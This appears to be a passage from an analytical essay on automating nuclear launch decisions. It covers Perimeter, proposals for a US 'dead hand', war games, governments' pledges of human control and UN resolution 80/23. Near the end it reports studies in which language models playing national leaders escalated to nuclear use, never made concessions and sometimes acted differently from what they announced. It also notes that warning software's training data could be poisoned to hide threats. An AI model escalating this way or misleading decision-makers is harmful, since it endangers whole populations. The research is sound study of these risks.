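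American courts have dealt with a much smaller version of this problem. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone who opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. The gun had badly wounded a trespasser. The court reasoned that owners may not do with a device what they could not lawfully do in person. Applied to nuclear retaliation, this rule resembles the Wrongful Intentions Principle. It would forbid the president to arm the machine if it would be wrong for her to order the attack herself. If Kavka is right, the rule has exceptions when arming the machine is likely to save millions of people.

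A president who orders a useless retaliation kills 100 million people. One who arms a machine to retaliate creates only a risk of those deaths, and she does so to prevent an attack. Arming the machine can therefore be less wrong than giving the order, or even right. But she could also leave the machine off and let whoever is in charge after an attack decide.

Suppose that an attack would kill 100 million people and retaliation another 100 million. If leaders would retaliate only half the time, the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. A machine that was certain to retaliate would cut this to 1 in 2,000. The expected deaths each year would be:

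- with a human decision, 0.001 × 150 million = 150,000
- with the machine, 0.0005 × 200 million = 100,000

The machine saves 50,000 expected lives a year, provided it never launches by mistake. If a mistaken launch would start a war that killed 200 million people, an added risk of 1 in 4,000 a year would cancel the benefit. Nobody could test the machine long enough to show that the risk was lower. The machine would also have to deter attacks very well. If it reduced the chance of an attack by only a tenth, expected deaths would rise to 180,000 a year even without a mistaken launch, because it would retaliate every time deterrence failed.

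Lewis gives another reason to keep the decision open. He thinks the paradox does not apply to real nuclear deterrence, because no president could know that retaliation would be useless. After a large attack she might know roughly where some bombs had exploded, but not how much of the country was left. The best way to protect the survivors might be to surrender, or it might be to destroy the enemy's unfired missiles. Lewis thinks it is enough to intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, retaliation would be right. Even a strike confined to missiles would do terrible damage, so the threat would still be frightening.

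If Lewis is right, a country gives up a great deal and gains very little by building a machine that always retaliates. The machine would carry out the president's earlier choice even if surrender had become the only way to save anyone. Engineers could program it to allow for surrender, but the enemy could then no longer be certain of retaliation, and creating that certainty was the reason for building the machine. An off switch would also make retaliation uncertain. If a surviving president can use it, she still has the final decision, and leaving the machine on amounts to ordering the attack.

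### Eisenhower's commanders and Perimeter

Governments can also prepare for the death of their leaders by authorising other people to retaliate, which strategists call predelegation. Declassified documents show that in 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to get his decision, and that detailed instructions followed in 1959. Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst who studied nuclear command in the Pacific at the time, later wrote that some commanders had passed the authority further down. That claim rests largely on his account of what officers told him.

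A commander with this authority could still ask whether an attack had happened and whether retaliation would do any good. He would be responsible for his decision, and Eisenhower would be responsible for trusting him to make it. Predelegation is also dangerous, because a frightened commander might misuse his authority or misunderstand an order. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford, lists it among the conditions that make accidental nuclear use more likely.

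The Soviet Union built a more automated system, called Perimeter and nicknamed the "dead hand", in case an attack on Moscow prevented its leaders from ordering retaliation. Most of what outsiders know about how it worked comes from interviews with former officers and engineers, such as those the journalist David Hoffman used in *The Dead Hand* (2009). By his account, Soviet leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the leaders could no longer be reached, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. Hoffman reports that the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version but did not build it.

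Accounts of the human role differ. Andersen's Atlantic article, *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, does not mention the officers in the bunker. It describes a machine that, after losing contact with the Kremlin, would check for flashes and radioactivity over Moscow and launch all the remaining missiles if it detected them. Both accounts require somebody to activate the system beforehand. Hoffman's account is more detailed and fits Lin's statement that in every known arrangement a leader decides and a chain of people transmits the order. But even if Hoffman is right, the officers would know little beyond the sensor readings and the loss of communications.

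Andersen also reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still on "combat duty", and that a former leader of those forces said in 2018 that it had been improved. Neither statement shows how much the system now depends on people, and both men had an interest in making foreign governments believe it works.

Perimeter could do little to deter the United States because the Soviet government kept it secret. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, told interviewers that it had another purpose, which was to make a hasty human decision less likely. Leaders who were sure that somebody would retaliate after their deaths could wait to see whether an alarm was false. Perimeter also required nuclear explosions, which are much better evidence of an attack than a radar warning.

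### An American dead hand?

In August 2019 the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin proposed in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States consider an automated system of its own. They argued that new weapons are leaving presidents too little time to respond. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, while land-based missiles take about 30 minutes and submarine-launched ones about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might hit its target six minutes after launch.

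Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses based on its own assessment of the threat, and direct the launch. They say that making this choice would take the system well beyond Perimeter. They also discuss three alternatives: forces that could better survive a first strike, a policy of attacking first when intelligence shows that an enemy is about to attack, and weapons placed close enough to rivals to give them equally short warning.

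Lowther and McGiffin's argument is more tentative than their title. They write that the United States "may need" such a system, and concede that a machine cannot learn from repeated nuclear wars as it can from repeated games of Go. They also say that their main concern is the shrinking decision time, not which solution the country adopts. Still, in March 2024 the military affairs website War on the Rocks published another article by them on the subject, under the title *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. Their proposal is hard to reconcile with Lin's claim that nobody has seriously suggested letting a computer decide to launch.

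O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replies that the new weapons change less than has been claimed. Russia's Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres towards its target, is slower than an ordinary missile over a long distance, so a president would have more time to respond. The nuclear torpedo Poseidon could threaten a port but could hardly reach the air force base in Nebraska from which the United States commands its nuclear forces. Cruise missiles fired by submarines near Washington could arrive with little warning, but that was already true during the Cold War.

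O'Brien also doubts that a machine could cope with the information available in a crisis. A Go program always has accurate data on where the stones are, whereas an enemy would feed false data to American sensors and might destroy some of them. This is especially worrying because the proposed system, unlike Perimeter, would respond to incoming weapons without waiting for explosions, so a false alarm could start a war.

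He ends with a rule from a 1970s IBM training document that a computer must never make a management decision because it can never be held accountable. This is his weakest argument, because a president who approved the machine's responses in advance would be as accountable as one who gave the order on the day of an attack.

A better objection is that the United States does not need a machine to ensure that it can retaliate, because it always has missile submarines at sea. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, or a copy of Britain's letters of last resort, in which each prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A letter cannot launch missiles in response to a faulty sensor, and the officer who opens it can still judge whether to obey.

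Andersen reports that Lieutenant General John Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, responded to the idea by calling nuclear command "the one area I pause", even though he knew of no stronger supporter of military AI than himself. Andersen also cites the peace researcher Michael Klare, who warns of a "flash war". If two countries automated their launch decisions, one machine might misread submarine movements and prepare to strike, and the other might respond to those preparations before anyone could intervene.

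### Schneider's war games

Some people seem to find automation attractive when they fear losing control of their weapons. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) describe a war game that 580 people played in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary country disputing a territory, the Gray Region, with an equally powerful rival. The teams each faced a low-intensity crisis and a higher-intensity one.

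Schneider and her colleagues randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams could hack the rival's nuclear command system, some learned that their own system was vulnerable, some were in both situations, and some were in neither. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could compare the groups to see how cyberweapons affected their decisions.

Teams that feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams that could hack the rival, because overconfidence encouraged them to attack its nuclear forces. But vulnerability did encourage teams to let lower-ranking commanders launch, or to rely on automation. Schneider and colleagues regard this finding as secondary but worrying, because such delegation could lead to accidental nuclear use.

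Schneider told Andersen that in many of the games, players wanted to automate their launch capability completely, and that this had unsettled her more than predelegation did. According to Andersen, the players have included former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers. The players usually gave vague instructions, without explaining how the system would recognise an attack or whether anyone could build it before the crisis ended.

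"Many" is Schneider's description in an interview, not a count. The game lasted a few hours and the players knew that nobody would die, so it cannot show how often real leaders would make the same choice. The designers told some players that their communications were vulnerable, which made automation more appealing. Because they chose those players at random, the result is still good evidence that fear of losing communications can push people towards automation, at least in a game.

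Schneider calls the players' hope that AI would reduce uncertainty "wishful thinking", since leaders may not understand how uncertain the algorithms are. A president who armed such a system during a crisis might know very little about when it would launch. That ignorance would hardly excuse her, because she would have chosen to rely on a machine she knew nobody had tested.

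## What have nuclear-armed states promised, and what does the promise leave out?

The United States, Britain, France, China and India have all declared that people will, or should, control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In several countries, then, a president who let a machine launch a retaliatory strike would be going against a public commitment. But the declarations cover different parts of the decision, and very little of their content is law.

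### What five governments have said

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That year, the United States, Britain and France jointly made a very similar promise to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters most because it extends the promise to the warnings and analysis that reach a leader. But each government decides for itself which actions are "critical".

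In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that their countries should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", wording that appears in UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The promise covers only the decision. China would still have kept it if software detected an attack, assessed it and recommended a response, and Xi then approved that response.

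India's promise is equally narrow. Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament, told a UN committee on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as News India Times (2026) reports. In the same speech, India said it was ready to turn its policy of never using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal agreement. A year earlier, it had declared that humans "would" take such decisions, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). By saying "should", India stated a principle for everyone rather than describing its own conduct, as it had with "would".

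The US Congress wrote a related policy into the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year. Under the act, artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The act also mentions the checks that an order is genuine, but not the information on which a president decides. In 2023, some members of Congress had proposed a stricter bill to bar federal money for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it had not passed when Congress adopted the 2025 act.

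| Statement | What people are to control | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | No. A later president can replace it |
| Joint statement by the United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Much the same, for each country | No. It is a political promise |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No. It is a political understanding |
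| US defence act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | It is law, but it states a policy and sets no penalty |
| India, 2025 and 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No. It is a political statement |

A government's public promise can sometimes be binding under international law. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France was bound by its announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because France had made them publicly and intended to be bound. That intention would be hard to prove here, since Britain and France present their promise as a description of long-standing policy.

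### Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

Russia's published doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for its president, but it does not rule out software that advises him or an order he gives in advance to a system like Perimeter. In Pakistan the decision belongs to the National Command Authority, a committee under the prime minister, and this arrangement does not rule out advisory software or advance orders either. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it can hardly explain in public how it would control them.

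North Korea has come close to promising the opposite. A 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear forces, but also provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. This need not involve a machine, since officers could carry out a plan Kim had approved beforehand. Either way, the law is meant to convince enemies that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation.

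### Would any government delegate the launch?

One could argue that these promises are unnecessary, because no government would give a machine the power to launch. Lin observes that nobody has seriously proposed it, which supports this view. Leaders guard their power, and a machine that could start a nuclear war against their wishes would threaten them as much as anyone.

The argument is much weaker when leaders fear being killed or cut off from their forces. That fear lay behind Eisenhower's predelegation and the Soviet Perimeter system, and it made automation attractive to many players in Schneider's war games. A promise made in calm times could help in such a crisis, because officials could cite it against a frightened leader.

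If most leaders want to keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons anyway, they give up little by promising to do so. Restricting the software that warns and advises them would be a greater sacrifice, because they could lose speed or information that their rivals have.

### Resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by Mexico, that would go further. It "demands" that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until all nuclear weapons are gone. This covers far more than the launch. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) lists what such systems do: they help commanders to understand the situation, plan, decide, manage their forces and transmit orders.

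The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons, and to explain voluntarily how they put this into practice. It called for common understandings and confidence-building measures. It also put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session, without committing to another resolution.

The resolution is not legally binding, even though it uses the word "demands". When Mexico introduced the draft, it assured other governments that the resolution would cost nothing and set up no new process, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

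The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, although five of them had publicly endorsed leaving the decision to humans.

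Governments also voted separately on two paragraphs of the resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The paragraph that put the subject on the 2026 agenda passed by 104 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The paragraph warning that AI's technical limitations could lead to accidental nuclear use passed by 104 to 7, with 47 abstentions. Switzerland supported the resolution as a whole but had abstained on that warning in committee because it seemed to confuse the risks of AI with those of computers in general.

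### Why they did not vote for it

The most common complaint was that the text neglected AI's benefits. Mennesson and Harjani report that the United States, Britain and France gave this reason, and that China gave a similar one. India said that AI might improve nuclear command and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

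The complaint is partly accurate. The resolution mentions opportunities, but mainly for verifying disarmament, and contains little about making existing arsenals safer. Australia and Switzerland made much the same criticism but still voted in favour, so a government that cared more about human control than about balance could have done the same.

Russia objected that governments have no shared definition of AI or of human control, which would leave any commitment open to conflicting interpretations. India also said that some of the concepts needed more discussion. The objection is fair, and Switzerland agreed that the text did not explain what human control requires for nuclear weapons. But Biden and Xi affirmed human control despite the same vagueness, and India endorsed a human decision in the statement that explained its abstention.

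The disagreement was also about who should set the rules. Russia wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter mainly among themselves. Mennesson and Harjani think these states were guarding against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) connects the American vote with the Trump administration's hostility to global governance of AI. The United States had argued against such governance when it opposed a broader resolution on military AI, so the same objection may explain this vote.

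Pakistan thought the resolution was too narrow because it left out nuclear risks from AI beyond command systems, and complained that it ignored differences in how much states disclose. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious in order to win over nuclear-armed states, which "still elected to turn their back".

Promising that a human will make the decision is different from accepting human control of whole systems, and that difference may be enough to explain an abstention by India or China. It explains less about Britain, France and the United States, because their 2022 promise already covers "informing" the decision. Their reluctance probably had more to do with letting other countries ask how they keep that promise.

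### Before the leader is asked

Suppose that satellites detect what may be missile launches. Software classifies the signals as twelve missiles, infers that the enemy means to destroy the country's silos, and predicts a second wave. It then shows the president three possible responses with a six-minute countdown, and she chooses one.

A human has decided, as Biden and Xi said a human should. But software has shaped that decision at four points:

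- **Warning:** it determined what counted as a missile.
- **Assessment:** it interpreted the enemy's intentions, which nobody can observe directly.
- **Options:** it reduced many possible responses to three, and waiting may not have been among them.
- **Time:** the countdown told her when she had to stop asking questions.

Software can go wrong at these points without anyone noticing. Mennesson and Harjani point out that an enemy could secretly tamper with the training data so that the software ignores certain threats. They also warn that a machine's recommendation can look more objective than a person's, which makes automation bias more likely.

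Outsiders would also find it very hard to tell whether a government was keeping its promise. Foreign inspectors might establish that a launch needs the president's code, but not whether the president had questioned her advisers or simply approved the first option on a screen.

### How responsible is the president?

Suppose the twelve missiles the software reported never existed, and the president killed 100 million people in response. She can say that the software misled her, but this is a good excuse only if her action would have been justified had the report been true. John, who thought the treadmill's button was a light switch, has a good excuse because there is nothing wrong with turning on a light.

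The president's excuse therefore depends on what she chose. If she destroyed cities, she would have to show that doing so would have been right after a real attack. Kavka and Lewis would deny that it was right if destroying the cities could no longer protect anyone. A strike on missiles about to be launched at her own people would be easier to excuse, because it might have saved many lives.

She also has less excuse for overlooking an option the computer left out than for believing a false report. She cannot discover in six minutes that a sensor is broken, but she does not need a computer to tell her that she can wait. If her advisers had assured her that waiting meant losing every missile, when submarines at sea could still have retaliated, they would share the blame. So would the officials who set the countdown, if they had no good reason for making it so short.

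Much of the president's responsibility comes from what she did before the alarm. She had months to ask how the software chose its options and to insist on an independent source of information. If she never asked, her ignorance is partly her own fault, which it would not be if the developers had lied to her. A leader who took office on the morning of the crisis would be much less responsible than one who had accepted the system for years.

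### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, on a scale Payne adapted from Herman Kahn.

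In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes made an action more severe than the one the player had chosen. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved making concessions.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end and lost all of them. In games with a deadline, it became far more willing to escalate and won three-quarters of them. This suggests that a model's caution in one test may not carry over to another. The result is weaker evidence about time pressure in a real crisis, because a president, unlike a player who knows which turn is the last, has to consider what the opponent will do afterwards.

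In an earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. Payne's models were much more capable and still used nuclear weapons, but his games put two nuclear-armed rivals in a direct confrontation, so the rates of nuclear use in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

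Neither study measured what happens when a model advises a person. Payne's models chose the actions themselves, in a contest they were trying to win. A person who receives advice can reject it, ask for more evidence or telephone an enemy leader. The 95% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war. An adviser could also be dangerous in a way that these games cannot detect. A model that would never choose a nuclear strike might still tell a president, confidently but wrongly, that an attack was under way.

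The games are more useful for showing which tendencies to look for in an adviser. If models never make concessions when they play a leader, an army should check whether they also leave concessions out when an official asks for a list of options. The models might well include them, since listing an option is different from choosing it.

A better experiment would give many groups of experienced officials the same imaginary crisis. Some groups would receive advice from a model, some from human staff, and some from a model whose advice the researchers had deliberately made worse. Comparing the groups' decisions would show how much the advice changed those decisions and how often the officials noticed bad advice. The drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues was similar, but used mostly untrained participants.

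### Uses that could lower the risk

Lin thinks people should judge each use of AI in nuclear forces separately, and that some uses could make nuclear war less likely. For example, a program that predicts when a missile part will fail can prevent accidents.

Faster analysis could even give a president more time to think. Suppose a missile fired from a submarine will arrive in 15 minutes. Detecting it takes 3 minutes, analysts need 5 to assess the warning, and transmitting and carrying out an order takes 4. The president has

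15 − 3 − 5 − 4 = 3 minutes.

If software cuts the assessment from 5 minutes to 1 without making it less accurate, she has 7 minutes to decide. Suppose an independent radar needs 5 minutes after the assessment to confirm or rule out an attack. With 3 minutes she would have to decide before the radar's report arrived, but with 7 she could wait for it and still have 2 minutes left.

The software makes a mistaken launch less likely only if the procedure gives her the extra minutes. Military planners might prefer to use them to launch sooner, so that more missiles escape destruction, and she would still have 3 minutes and no radar report. A government could promise to use any time its software saves to check the warning, which would do more for human control than repeating that a human makes the final decision.
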